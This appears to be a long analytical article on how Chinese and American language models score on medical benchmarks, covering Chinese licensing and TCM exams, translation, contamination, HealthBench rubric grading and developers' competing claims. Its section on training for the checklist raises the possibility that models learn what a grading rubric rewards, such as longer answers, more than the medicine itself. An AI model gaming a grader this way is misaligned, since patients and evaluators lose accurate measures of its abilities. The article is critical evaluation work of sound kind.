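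The gap between Chinese and American models was much larger on questions for a cardiology exam that hospital doctors take for promotion. *Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the models in February 2025 on 398 questions from an exercise book published in November 2023. On the first 300 questions, R1 got 281 right, V3 279, GPT-4o 220 and o1 207. The other 98 questions could have several correct options, with partial credit. Scores on these were lower, at 64.6 for V3, 64.3 for R1, 48.0 for GPT-4o and 46.3 for o1.

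The four models weren't tested under the same conditions. The testers ran DeepSeek's models through a programming interface at a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, but used ChatGPT through its website, where they couldn't see or change it. They acknowledge that this could have biased the results. They also report that the ChatGPT subscription allowed 50 o1 prompts a month, which is hard to reconcile with 398 separate questions in eight days. Oddly, o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, did worse than the older GPT-4o.

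The strangest result comes from *47B Mixture-of-Experts Beats 671B Dense Models on Chinese Medical Examinations* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 27 models on 2,800 questions from seven specialties, at attending and senior physician level. Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, scored highest with 74.3%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (64.1%), Qwen3-235B (58.8%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (57.5%).

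The paper's title misdescribes the models, since DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models are also mixtures of experts. The result therefore can't show that mixtures of experts beat dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

The test settings are a more likely explanation. Tseng and colleagues told every model to output a single letter, capped its output at 2,048 tokens and counted any invalid answer as wrong. A reasoning model such as R1 may reach the limit before it gives a letter, and it would then be marked wrong even if it had worked out the right diagnosis. R1 scored above 90% in the two other tests of Chinese exam questions, so its drop to 64% probably reflects the settings more than its medical knowledge.

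GPT-4o trailed the best Chinese model by 3 points on the CNMLE and by 20 on the cardiology exam. Chinese models might lead because they process Chinese text better, answer more accurately about Chinese medical practice, or were trained on more of the exam questions. These explanations predict different results if testers change the questions' language, country of origin or age.

### Language

Testers can isolate the effect of language by translating the same medical questions. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 56 models in 12 languages. They had Claude models translate the questions using a medical dictionary, wrote the prompts in the same language as the questions and ran every test five times.

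The HeadQA dataset consists of 2,218 questions from Spanish exams for health professionals. When translated into Chinese, these questions test how well a model reads medical Chinese without rewarding knowledge of Chinese guidelines.

| Language of the questions | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.3% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| English | 90.4% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Spanish (original) | 90.9% | 89.9% | 83.7% |
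| Swahili | 86.7% | 84.1% | 34.3% |
| Zulu | 79.6% | 77.4% | 29.9% |
| Yoruba | 71.6% | 69.8% | 33.4% |
| Wolof | 57.5% | 65.6% | 26.0% |

In Chinese, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are 0.02 points apart. GPT-5 scores 2.1 points lower in Chinese than in English and R1 scores 1.4 lower, so any special advantage R1 has in Chinese is less than a point here. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its "minimal" reasoning effort, which probably lowered its scores. The differences are larger in languages with little training text. GPT-5 leads by about 2 points in Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba, but R1 leads by 8 in Wolof.

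Language affects the scores of weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 86.3% in English and 61.9% in Chinese, which may help explain why an earlier Llama failed the CNMLE. Baichuan-M2 does well in Chinese and English but scores much lower in the African languages. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that Alibaba built on the same Qwen2.5 generation as Baichuan-M2, scored 85.0% in Chinese and 62.2% in Swahili. Baichuan's medical training therefore brought no visible gain in Chinese on this exam, and it may have weakened the model in languages that the training neglected.

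When the Shandong researchers gave GPT-4o their Chinese exam questions in English, its score fell from about 84% to 81%. They blamed errors in the translation, but this result too suggests that reading Chinese was not GPT-4o's main difficulty. If it had been, even an imperfect translation should have helped.

Results were more complicated in a test of radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. In November 2025 researchers gave four models 562 mock questions from a Chinese promotion exam, using the models' public websites with web search switched off. A senior radiation oncologist translated the questions into English, and a second checked the translation.

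| Model | Chinese | English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | 86.3% | 83.3% | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.2% | 80.8% | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6% | 82.2% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 76.2% | +1.1 |

GPT-5 gained only six questions from the change to English, so its errors didn't come from being unable to read Chinese. The researchers concluded that local knowledge mattered more than language. But they compared GPT-5's English score with Qwen's Chinese score. When all three models are tested in English, Qwen's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 11.2 points to 7.1, and DeepSeek's from 10.1 to 4.6. A good part of the Chinese models' lead therefore depended on the questions being in Chinese.

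### National guidelines

The same exam provides the best evidence on differences between countries. One question asks what share of all malignant tumours occurs in the head and neck. The answer in the Chinese key is 5–10%. Citing American Cancer Society figures, GPT-5 answered less than 5%, which is right for the United States but wrong for China. The Chinese share is higher partly because nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, is much more common in China.

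Two senior radiation oncologists reviewed GPT-5's 140 wrong answers and set aside 64 that had no explanation or were too ambiguous to classify. They attributed 16 of the remaining 76 to foreign statistics, 33 to foreign or international treatment standards, and 27 to false statements or faulty logic. National differences therefore explain 49 of the 76 errors they could classify (64%), and at least 35% of all 140.

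If all 49 of those answers had counted as correct, GPT-5 would have scored 471 out of 562, or 83.8%, only 14 questions behind Qwen. That calculation favors GPT-5, because the oncologists didn't sort the other models' errors, and Qwen and DeepSeek may also have lost marks for answers that would be right elsewhere.

The classification is open to dispute too. One published example concerns the radiation dose after surgery for stage I seminoma, a testicular cancer that hasn't spread. The Chinese answer key gives 20–30 gray. GPT-5 recommended 40–45 gray, which the researchers traced to international protocols for high-risk patients or for treatment after a relapse. But American guidelines also recommend about 20 gray for stage I, so GPT-5's answer would have been wrong in either country. If other cases among the 33 are like this one, national standards explain less of the gap than the count suggests.

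GPT-5's scores by type of question fit the idea that it lacked local knowledge. It scored 71.4% on the 346 questions about facts, such as a dose or a guideline rule, and 81.0% on the 216 that require reasoning about a patient. Qwen scored 85.3% and 88.0%, so its lead was about twice as large on facts as on reasoning.

This is hard to explain by where a model comes from, because Gemini scored 84.4% on the factual questions, less than a point behind Qwen, although Google built it mainly as a fast, cheap model. The researchers averaged Gemini's score with GPT-5's to get an "international" score of 78.8%, against 85.8% for the two Chinese models. Most of that 7-point gap is due to GPT-5. An American model can evidently learn a good deal of Chinese oncology, but GPT-5 either hadn't learned it or didn't use it here.

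The CNMLE's questions on policy and ethics offer another check, because they should depend heavily on Chinese law. GPT-4o did best on these in the Shandong test, with 24 out of 28. Four of the five Chinese models did worse on them than on questions of professional knowledge. There were too few questions to prove much about ethics, but the results are the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese models simply had a home advantage. Tseng and colleagues attributed 18% of their models' errors to guidelines specific to China and 31% to failures of multi-step reasoning.

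A user can also make up for a model's missing local knowledge fairly easily. The radiation oncology prompts told every model to follow Chinese practice but included no reference documents. A hospital could supply the relevant Chinese guideline with each question, and GPT-5 could then take the dose from the text instead of relying on its training. The exam score measures how well a model answers without such documents, which is a harder condition than most hospitals would choose.

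### Contamination

Old exam questions circulate widely in China. The Shandong researchers found the 2023 CNMLE on public websites. Liao and colleagues bought their 19 exam papers from test-preparation companies. Chinese developers may collect more of these questions for training than American developers do.

DeepSeek's models scored lower on newer papers, which is the pattern contamination would produce. R1 scored 93.6% and V3 93.3% on the papers from 2004 to 2013, and both scored 88.6% on those from 2014 to 2022. On the 2022 paper, R1 scored 85.3% and V3 85.0%. Older questions have had more time to spread across revision sites, so they are likely to appear more often in a model's training data.

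The exam could also have become harder, for instance by including more long cases. The Shandong researchers say the pass rate has been stable, which counts against this, but candidates may have become better prepared to match. Medical progress can't easily explain the decline, because where treatment has changed since 2004, the old answer key would be out of date and a current model should do worse on the old papers. Contamination is a plausible cause of at least part of the decline, but the yearly scores can't show how much.

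As a more direct check, three doctors in the Shandong study wrote 100 new CNMLE-style questions that no model could have seen. Baichuan scored 87% on them and GPT-4o 84%, nearly the same as their scores on the real exam. The researchers took this as a sign that the models weren't relying on memory or web search.

The new questions may have been easier, though, since Llama's score rose from 48% to 74% on them and Kimi's from 76% to 85%. If so, a model whose score stayed level could have lost an advantage from memorisation and gained as much from the easier questions. A score of 87% on 100 questions also has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the check could detect only heavy memorisation.

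The radiation oncology researchers searched the web for their questions and found no exact or near-exact copies, although they describe the questions as publicly available mock exams. They also looked for explanations that repeated the official ones word for word and found none. Neither check would detect a model that had learned the answers from a PDF and explained them in different words.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.4 points lower on that exam in English than in Chinese. A general weakness in medical English is unlikely to be the reason, because DeepSeek's R1 and V3 both scored higher in English than in Chinese on the translated Spanish exam. The oncology questions may have lost something in translation, such as the usual Chinese name of a treatment, or DeepSeek-V3.2 may have recognised some of them in their original wording. The two results come from different model versions and different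 exams, so comparing them can only raise these possibilities.

Xue and colleagues compiled their own question set from a printed book because they were worried about contamination. The book came out more than a year before R1 and V3, and they accept that its material may have been in the training data.

A clean test would use questions written after the developers had finished collecting training data, and keep them private until every model had answered. The annual CNMLE offers a good opportunity. Testers could run the models on the new paper, with web search off, before the answers reach revision sites, and compare the results with those on older papers. Human candidates' results would show whether the new paper was harder. Detecting a 3-point drop with reasonable confidence would require about 2,000 old and 2,000 new questions, or three to four years of papers for each set, and none of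 these studies comes close to that.

### Traditional Chinese medicine

If local knowledge gives Chinese models an advantage, that advantage should be clearest in traditional Chinese medicine (TCM). A TCM practitioner first identifies a *syndrome*, a pattern of symptoms and signs that doesn't correspond neatly to a Western disease. The practitioner then chooses a treatment principle and writes a prescription, usually for several herbs, each with its own dose.

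*LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 25,620 items for this field. The team came from Beijing Jiaotong University, several TCM hospitals, the drug company Tasly and other institutions. They tested 14 models without worked examples and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer. They ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort because it often exceeded that limit at high effort.

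For free answers and lists, the table gives F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's items that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the correct items that the model found. Suppose the practitioner prescribed 10 herbs and the model lists 14, of which 4 match. Precision is 4/14, or 29%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 33%.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Baichuan-M2 | GPT-5 |
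|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions (accuracy) | 95.0 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| The 400 hardest of these | 78.3 | 81.0 | 77.8 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Single-choice questions on patent medicines (accuracy) | 74.3 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 60.5 | 67.3 |
| Finding medical terms in classical texts (F1) | 60.8 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 47.5 |
| Finding medical terms in modern records (F1) | 63.1 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 58.1 | 71.7 |
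| Naming the syndrome (F1) | 22.0 | 22.9 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| Writing the prescription (F1) | 32.4 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 32.0 |
| Choosing the prescription from five (accuracy) | 89.1 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 90.6 |

DeepSeek and Qwen lead GPT-5 by 7 or 8 points on the licensing questions. These come from exams held between 2000 and 2016, and Hua and colleagues say they are the only part of the benchmark that could plausibly overlap with web pages. Contamination can't fully explain the results, however, because DeepSeek also leads by 6 or 7 points on new questions about patent medicines, the standardised ready-made remedies sold in China. The official drug reference and package inserts behind those questions are public, though.

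Qwen3-32B drafted the questions on patent medicines and on basic TCM knowledge, and TCM practitioners then reviewed them. Qwen3-32B was also one of the 14 models tested, which complicates the comparison. On the single-choice questions about basic knowledge, it tied for first place with both DeepSeek models at 86.1%, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B. But its lead over GPT-5, which scored 85.4%, was small.

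The type of Chinese does affect how well models find medical terms, so a single score for "Chinese" would hide differences in performance. GPT-5 is the best of the models at this task in modern Chinese patient records, but the worst of the five in the table in classical texts, which use the older literary language.

The Chinese models lose their lead when the task is writing prescriptions. GPT-5 lists more herbs than DeepSeek-V3.1, so it includes more of those the practitioner prescribed (40% recall against 30%), but a smaller share of the herbs it lists are correct (28% precision against 37%). Even when the herbs matched the practitioner's, the models' doses were off by about 4 grams on average.

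The F1 score measures how closely each answer matches what one well-known practitioner prescribed. Another practitioner might reasonably have chosen other herbs, so an F1 of 32 doesn't mean that two thirds of the prescription was bad medicine. When the models only had to pick the practitioner's prescription out of five, they succeeded about 90% of the time. The models worked from written notes alone, while a TCM practitioner would examine the patient's tongue and pulse.

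### Scores near the ceiling

A ranking based on half a point could easily change with another set of questions or another run. DeepSeek-V3.1 led R1 by that much on the TCM licensing questions, 95.5% to 95.0%, a difference of about nine questions out of 1,832. Each score has a margin of error of about one point either way. For a score of 91% on a single CNMLE paper of 600 questions, the margin is about 2.3 points. R1's scores ranged from 93.3% to 94.0% when Liao and colleagues gave it the same paper three times.

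The questions that models still get wrong are often poor at distinguishing between them. R1 and V3 each got about 1,000 of the 11,400 CNMLE questions wrong, including 715 that both missed. The Shandong test had 16 questions that all six of the stronger models got wrong, and on 3 of them all six chose the same wrong option. Some of these questions must be hard, but others may have an outdated answer key or two defensible answers, like the one on drug elimination, and a better model won't necessarily get those right.

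On the Chinese translation of the Spanish exam, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 87.6% and 88.9%. The Chinese version no longer distinguishes these models, although they clearly differ on the same questions in Yoruba, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.4%.

Testers can try to restore the spread in scores by keeping only the hardest questions, as Hua and colleagues did. On the remaining TCM licensing questions, GPT-5 scored 29 points below DeepSeek-V3.1. But they chose the hard questions mainly by how badly the 14 models had done on them, and a question with a wrong answer key would also seem hard by that measure. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 14.5% on the hard set, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. One would expect scores below chance when testers select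 questions partly because the models got them wrong.

Ordinary licensing questions are even less useful for comparing newer models. The most recent models in these tests date from the second half of 2025, and DeepSeek's already scored above 90% on such questions. A 2026 model can improve on that by a few points at most, and a tester would struggle to separate the gain from the effects of luck, memorised questions and errors in the answer key.

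## HealthBench and grading conversations by checklist

An exam can show that a model knows the right dose of a drug, but not how it would reply to a worried parent who has left out important details. Testing this requires grading free-text replies. OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to do this for thousands of conversations. Baichuan and Ant have since used it, or the newer HealthBench Professional, to argue that their models beat OpenAI's.

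### How HealthBench marks an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. OpenAI created them with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and they cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

*Baichuan-M2* reproduces one of the harder conversations, in which a junior doctor in obstetrics asks about a patient who is 32 weeks pregnant and has gestational diabetes. She takes 16 units of long-acting insulin, but her fasting glucose is still about 105 mg/dl, and the American guideline recommends stepping up treatment above 95. The doctor asks whether to raise the dose to 20 units. Baichuan praised M2's free-text answer for suggesting a cautious increase, warning about low blood sugar, recommending checks on the fetus and involving a diabetes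 educator. It faulted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for overlooking the risk of low blood sugar. With a rubric, a grader can give or withhold credit for each of these points, whereas an exam would offer a few options, one of them correct.

The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten for each conversation. Every criterion falls under accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context or following instructions. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge model and decides whether the answer meets each one. The score for the conversation is

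sum of the points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points available

Faults carry negative points, which lower the top of the fraction but leave the bottom unchanged. In the earlier example of a baby with a fever, the rubric gave +10 for telling the parent to see a doctor that day, +5 for asking the baby's age and −8 for recommending aspirin. An answer that sends the parent to a doctor but recommends aspirin scores (10 − 8) ÷ 15 = 2/15, or 0.13. Baichuan's training reward gives the same answer a higher score.

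| Answer | HealthBench score | Baichuan's training reward |
|---|---|---|
| See a doctor, asks the age | 15/15 = 1.00 | 23/23 = 1.00 |
| See a doctor | 10/15 = 0.67 | 18/23 = 0.78 |
| See a doctor, give aspirin | 2/15 = 0.13 | 10/23 = 0.43 |
| Blank | 0/15 = 0 | 8/23 = 0.35 |
| Give aspirin | −8/15 = −0.53 | 0/23 = 0 |

A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, usually multiplied by 100, and OpenAI counts a negative average as 0. GPT-4o scored 0.0 on the hardest conversations. Some of its answers may have been good, but it lost at least as many points to penalties as it earned.

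OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against doctors' and found that the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another, The Decoder reported. That is a reasonable standard for a single verdict, but GPT-4.1 could still be consistently biased. If it tends to give credit whenever an answer mentions a point, however briefly, long answers will have an advantage in every conversation, and averaging over 5,000 conversations won't remove it.

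OpenAI also had doctors write answers, and those working without AI scored lowest. In September 2024, doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, the unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers. OpenAI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because doctors don't normally write chat replies to medical questions. A doctor who tells the parent in two sentences to come in today may be giving good care but still miss most of a ten-item checklist.

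HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that most models handled badly when OpenAI released it. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated, and models score much higher on it. In a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5, the reasoning version scored 95.7 on Consensus and 46.2 on Hard, while GPT-4o scored 88.7 and 0.0. Developers therefore compete mainly on Hard and on the full set, where there is still room to improve.

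### Baichuan's scores against OpenAI's

The table compares the HealthBench scores of Baichuan's M2 and M3 with those of competing OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 is HealthBench's standard judge, although the M3 paper names it as the judge only for ScanBench, Baichuan's own consultation test.

| Model | Release | Full HealthBench | Hard | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 | OpenAI |
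| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 57.6 | 30.0 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | August 2025 | 67.2 | 46.2 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | August 2025 | 64.1 | 40.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | August 2025 | 54.3 | 25.5 | OpenAI |
| Baichuan-M2 | August 2025 | 60.1 | 34.7 | Baichuan |
| GPT-5.2-High | December 2025 | 63.3 | 42.0 | Baichuan |
| Baichuan-M3 | Early 2026 | 65.1 | 44.4 | Baichuan |

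M2's result was impressive for a model with 32 billion parameters. It beat gpt-oss-120b, which has nearly four times as many, by 2.5 points on the full test and 4.7 on Hard. This comparison uses the scores OpenAI published for gpt-oss-120b. Baichuan also said M2 beat o3, but the lead on the full test was only 0.3 points.

Baichuan wrote that M2 and GPT-5 were the only two models to score above 32 on Hard. That is true only if all versions of GPT-5 count as one model, because GPT-5 mini scored 40.3. Whether M2 beats GPT-5 on Hard also depends on the version, since M2 scored 11.5 points below the reasoning version and 9.2 points above the version that answers without extended reasoning.

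On Consensus, M2 performed about as well as the closed models Baichuan compared it with. Those models were already close to the maximum score, so M2 had little room to beat them. M2 scored higher than most of them on Hard.

*Baichuan-M3* claims a new state of the art for M3, reporting that it beat GPT-5.2-High by 1.8 points on the full test and 2.4 on Hard. Ant's AntAngelMed scored 39.6 on Hard in the same comparison. But according to published figures, OpenAI's older GPT-5 had outscored M3 six months earlier, by 2.1 points on the full test and 1.8 on Hard. Baichuan knew about GPT-5's Hard score of 46.2, since it had quoted it in the M2 paper.

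### Why GPT-5 outscored GPT-5.2

OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become 4 points worse at medicine between August and December 2025. The choice of questions can't explain the drop, because both models answered the same 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard. Random variation between runs should also mostly average out over that many answers. The remaining explanations are the test settings and the way the two models write.

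OpenAI tested GPT-5 itself. Baichuan doesn't say whether it ran GPT-5.2 or took the scores from elsewhere, and the only setting it gives is the high reasoning effort in the model's name. The M3 paper refers readers to the project's code repository for the prompts. Small differences in setup could affect the scores. If one tester's prompt asks for a concise answer, or a length limit cuts the answer off, the model will miss criteria it would otherwise have met.

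GPT-5.2 may also have written shorter answers than GPT-5 without any such instruction, and OpenAI's later results suggest that length can affect scores. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that collects published results, lists a raw score of 55.6 for a GPT-5.6 model from OpenAI's June 2026 preview, nearly 12 points below GPT-5's raw score. The newer model's answers averaged 1,764 characters, or roughly 300 English words. OpenAI now also publishes a score that corrects for the advantage of long answers. This correction raises the GPT-5.6 model's score to 57.0, but a fair comparison would also need GPT-5's adjusted score.

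On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reported scores of 46.2 for GPT-5 and 45.9 for GPT-5.2, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, another page of collected results. (GPT-5 also scored 46.2 on HealthBench Hard, by coincidence.) Because these two scores come from the same company and are nearly equal, the 4-point drop on Hard is more likely to come from different settings or a different style of answer than from a loss of medical ability, though the two tests contain different tasks.

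Either explanation weakens Baichuan's claim. M3's lead over GPT-5.2 on Hard is 2.4 points, which is smaller than the unexplained 4.2-point gap between two OpenAI models on the same test. A tester could settle the matter by running M3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with the same prompt, length limit and judge, and reporting the average length of the answers. M3's weights are public, so an outsider could do this for as long as OpenAI offers the two older models.

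### LingSante on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test chatbots on the kind of work clinicians bring to them. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from about 15,000 candidates and deliberately over-represented difficult cases. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who introduced the test, also collected answers from doctors in the matching specialty, who had unlimited time and web access. The best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than the doctors.

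That system also scored much higher than the same model on its own. Wizwand lists 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for plain GPT-5.4, so whatever OpenAI had built around the model added nearly 11 points. By comparison, the newest plain models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were within 4.3 points of one another.

Ant published LingSante-3.1-flash in November 2026 with a table of results. According to Le Fil IA, the model scored 65.72 on HealthBench Professional, against 64.18 for GPT-6 Astra and 61.19 for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal also reports the 65.72 and attributes it to Ant's own testing. The rivals' scores are less certain, because Le Fil IA published a software-generated summary of a MarkTechPost article about the model card without anyone reading it first. Readers who want to rely on those scores can check the card's evaluation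 section.

| Test | LingSante-3.1-flash | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 65.72 | GPT-6 Astra 64.18, Claude Opus 5.5 61.19 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 94.50 | 97.33 (model not named) |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 56.09 | Gemini 4 Argon 73.40 |
| InclusionMed index | 45.064 | Fifth of 23 configurations, behind four closed models |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 94.10 | None given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 26.5 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro 67.2 |

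To Ant's credit, the results include tests on which its model loses, one of them by 17 points. But they don't quite match Ant's announcement that LingSante ranked second only to GPT-6 Astra on tests of professional medical behaviour. LingSante is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, and behind four closed models on the InclusionMed index. Ant may have been referring to another measure.

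As with M3, the reports don't say who ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, at what reasoning effort, or whether the scores are raw or length-adjusted. If LingSante's score is raw and a rival's is adjusted, the two aren't comparable. LingSante would also have an advantage if Ant gave it search tools but ran the others without them. The 11-point difference between GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians gives an idea of how large that advantage might be.

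Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, measured LingSante at 23.3% on long-context medical reasoning. Faisal presents this as a reminder that companies' own results and outside tests often differ. But a low score on one test doesn't contradict a high score on another, and readers would need GPT-6 Astra's score on the same test to interpret the 23.3%.

### How much a small lead means

Even with identical settings, a small lead can depend on which conversations happen to be in the test. The developers' announcements don't give margins of error, but a rough one is easy to work out.

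M3's 2.4-point lead on Hard falls just inside the 95% margin of error, which is about 2.6 points if a model's scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points. The 30-point figure is an assumption, but scores do vary a lot between conversations, since a single criterion can be worth a third of the marks. With that standard deviation, the average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of 30 ÷ √1,000, or 0.95 points. The standard error of the difference between two models, treated as independent, is √2 times as large, or 1.34 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

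The next table applies the same assumption to the other comparisons.

| Comparison | Conversations | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 over o3, full HealthBench | 5,000 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| M2 over o3, Hard | 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| M3 over GPT-5.2-High, full HealthBench | 5,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| M3 over GPT-5.2-High, Hard | 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| LingSante over GPT-6 Astra, Professional | 525 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
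| LingSante over Claude Opus 5.5, Professional | 525 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

M3's lead is smaller on the full test than on Hard, but it is less likely to be due to chance because the full test has five times as many conversations. LingSante's lead over GPT-6 Astra is less than half the margin of error. On a different set of 525 similar tasks, GPT-6 Astra could easily have scored higher.

These margins are probably too wide. Both models answered the same conversations, and those that are difficult for one are usually difficult for the other. A *paired* analysis subtracts one model's score from the other's for each conversation, so the shared difficulty cancels out. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on Hard shrinks from 2.6 to 1.9 points, and M3's lead exceeds it. A correlation of about 0.17 would be enough. LingSante's lead over GPT-6 Astra would exceed its margin only if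 the correlation were above 0.8, which would be high for two models from different companies. A developer that has both models' scores for every conversation can do this calculation in minutes.

The evidence that LingSante trails on MedQA, the American licensing questions, is stronger than the evidence that it leads on HealthBench Professional. If Ant used the usual 1,273 MedQA questions, the 2.8-point difference amounts to 36 questions, and the margin of error, treating the two models' scores as independent, is only about 1.5 points.

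A lead can also be statistically real without mattering much to patients. If every rubric looked like the one for the baby with a fever, asking the baby's age would be worth 33 points, and a model that asked in 72 more conversations out of 1,000 would gain 2.4 points, which is M3's lead on Hard. The average score would rise just as much if the model recommended aspirin in 45 fewer conversations, though that would be a far more important improvement.

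OpenAI also included a measure based on the worst of several answers to the same question, which is closer to what a hospital would worry about. The M3 paper gives only average scores for HealthBench, so M3 could be better than GPT-5.2 on average but have a lower worst-case score, or the other way round.

### Training for the checklist

Baichuan's rubric training scores answers in nearly the same way as HealthBench. The formulas differ, but they rank the answers to any given question in the same order. In the fever example, the training reward always equals (15 × HealthBench score + 8) ÷ 23. Baichuan uses its own training questions and criteria, so this isn't contamination. It resembles preparing for an essay exam by writing hundreds of practice essays marked under the real exam's scheme.

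Baichuan also used HealthBench during development, to check M2's bonus for brevity on part of the test and to compare training methods for M3. Choosing the method that scores best on a test tends to raise the final score on that test slightly, even if no test questions are in the training data. However, Baichuan kept M3's fact-checking rewards even though they lowered the model's score by 1.1 points.

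OpenAI's models may have a similar advantage. In June 2026 OpenAI described a network of more than 260 doctors across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties, nearly the same profile as the group behind HealthBench. These doctors had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and also uses their work to improve ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't say whether the rubrics serve directly as training rewards, but its models are evidently learning what doctors much like HealthBench's prefer.

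This kind of training could teach a model good habits, such as asking about other medicines before recommending a painkiller. It could also teach the model what the marking scheme rewards, for example that adding a sentence about when to seek help usually earns a point. Either would raise the HealthBench score, and so far there is evidence for both.

There is some evidence that M3 learned good habits, because it improved on M2 most clearly in asking for missing information and taking the patient's circumstances into account. M2 was weak in these areas, scoring 48.0 on awareness of context and 67.2 on completeness. Baichuan attributes the gain to M3's practice at interviewing simulated patients. If that is right, a skill from long interviews carried over to HealthBench, where the model writes a single reply. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because HealthBench also gives points for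 asking questions.

The strongest evidence for the other explanation is that the version of M3 without those fact-checking rewards scored higher on HealthBench than the final model, even though its share of refuted claims was nearly twice as high.

LingSante's results would also fit a model that had learned the form of the test better than the medicine. It leads narrowly on HealthBench Professional, which uses rubrics, and trails on MedQA, which has an answer key. But it could equally be that LingSante communicates well and has less medical knowledge than its rivals, which would be a respectable result for some uses.

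The most direct test of whether M3 has learned good habits would be to have doctors compare its answers with GPT-5.2's, without a checklist and without knowing which model wrote which. They could choose the answer they would rather send to the patient and mark anything false or dangerous. If M3 has learned good habits, it should win there too. OpenAI did something similar for its own models, with a panel of doctors comparing answers from ChatGPT models with answers written by other doctors, 3,500 in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers highest. However, OpenAI ran the study itself, and the panel rated accuracy, communication, completeness and instruction following, which are four of HealthBench's five categories. Doctors who had no connection to either company and used their own criteria would provide better evidence.

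The effect of length is easier to check, because a tester could limit every model's answers to 1,500 characters and grade the new answers. A leading model should keep most of its lead if it has learned to choose the most important advice, but its score would fall more than its rivals' scores if it has learned to cover everything.

Testing M3 on HealthBench Professional would also help, because M3 came out first and Baichuan can't have used that test to choose its training methods. OpenAI reports a score of 45.9 for GPT-5.2 on it, and anyone with enough hardware could run both models under the same settings. If M3's lead disappeared, that would suggest its training suited the original HealthBench better than clinical work in general. If the lead remained, the case for good habits would be stronger but not conclusive, since the newer test also grades answers against rubrics.

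A before-and-after comparison of LingSante with the general Ling-3.1-flash could show whether medical training improved its diagnoses or mainly how it presents advice, if the comparison covered HealthBench Professional, MedQA and a set of unpublished cases with confirmed diagnoses. If training added 10 points on HealthBench Professional but nothing on the diagnoses, most of the gain would concern presentation, which may still be useful to patients. If the model also diagnosed more cases correctly, HealthBench's marking scheme couldn't explain that improvement.

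## MedBench, China's national test platform

MedBench is the largest Chinese benchmark for medical models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, runs it with hospitals across the country. The benchmark's tasks follow Chinese guidelines, yet American models took first place in the results the lab published in November 2025. Those results are weak evidence of how the best Chinese models compare, because the lab named only two Chinese models among those it tested, and neither was among the strongest available.

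*MedBench* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 40,041 questions from exam exercises and medical reports. Later that year, a second paper called *MedBench* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) described a testing system for Chinese medical models. Version 4 (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *MedBench v4*) has more than 700,000 tasks, which clinicians from over 500 hospitals, medical societies and universities helped refine and check. These institutions also supply patient cases without identifying details, and can use the platform to decide which model to buy.

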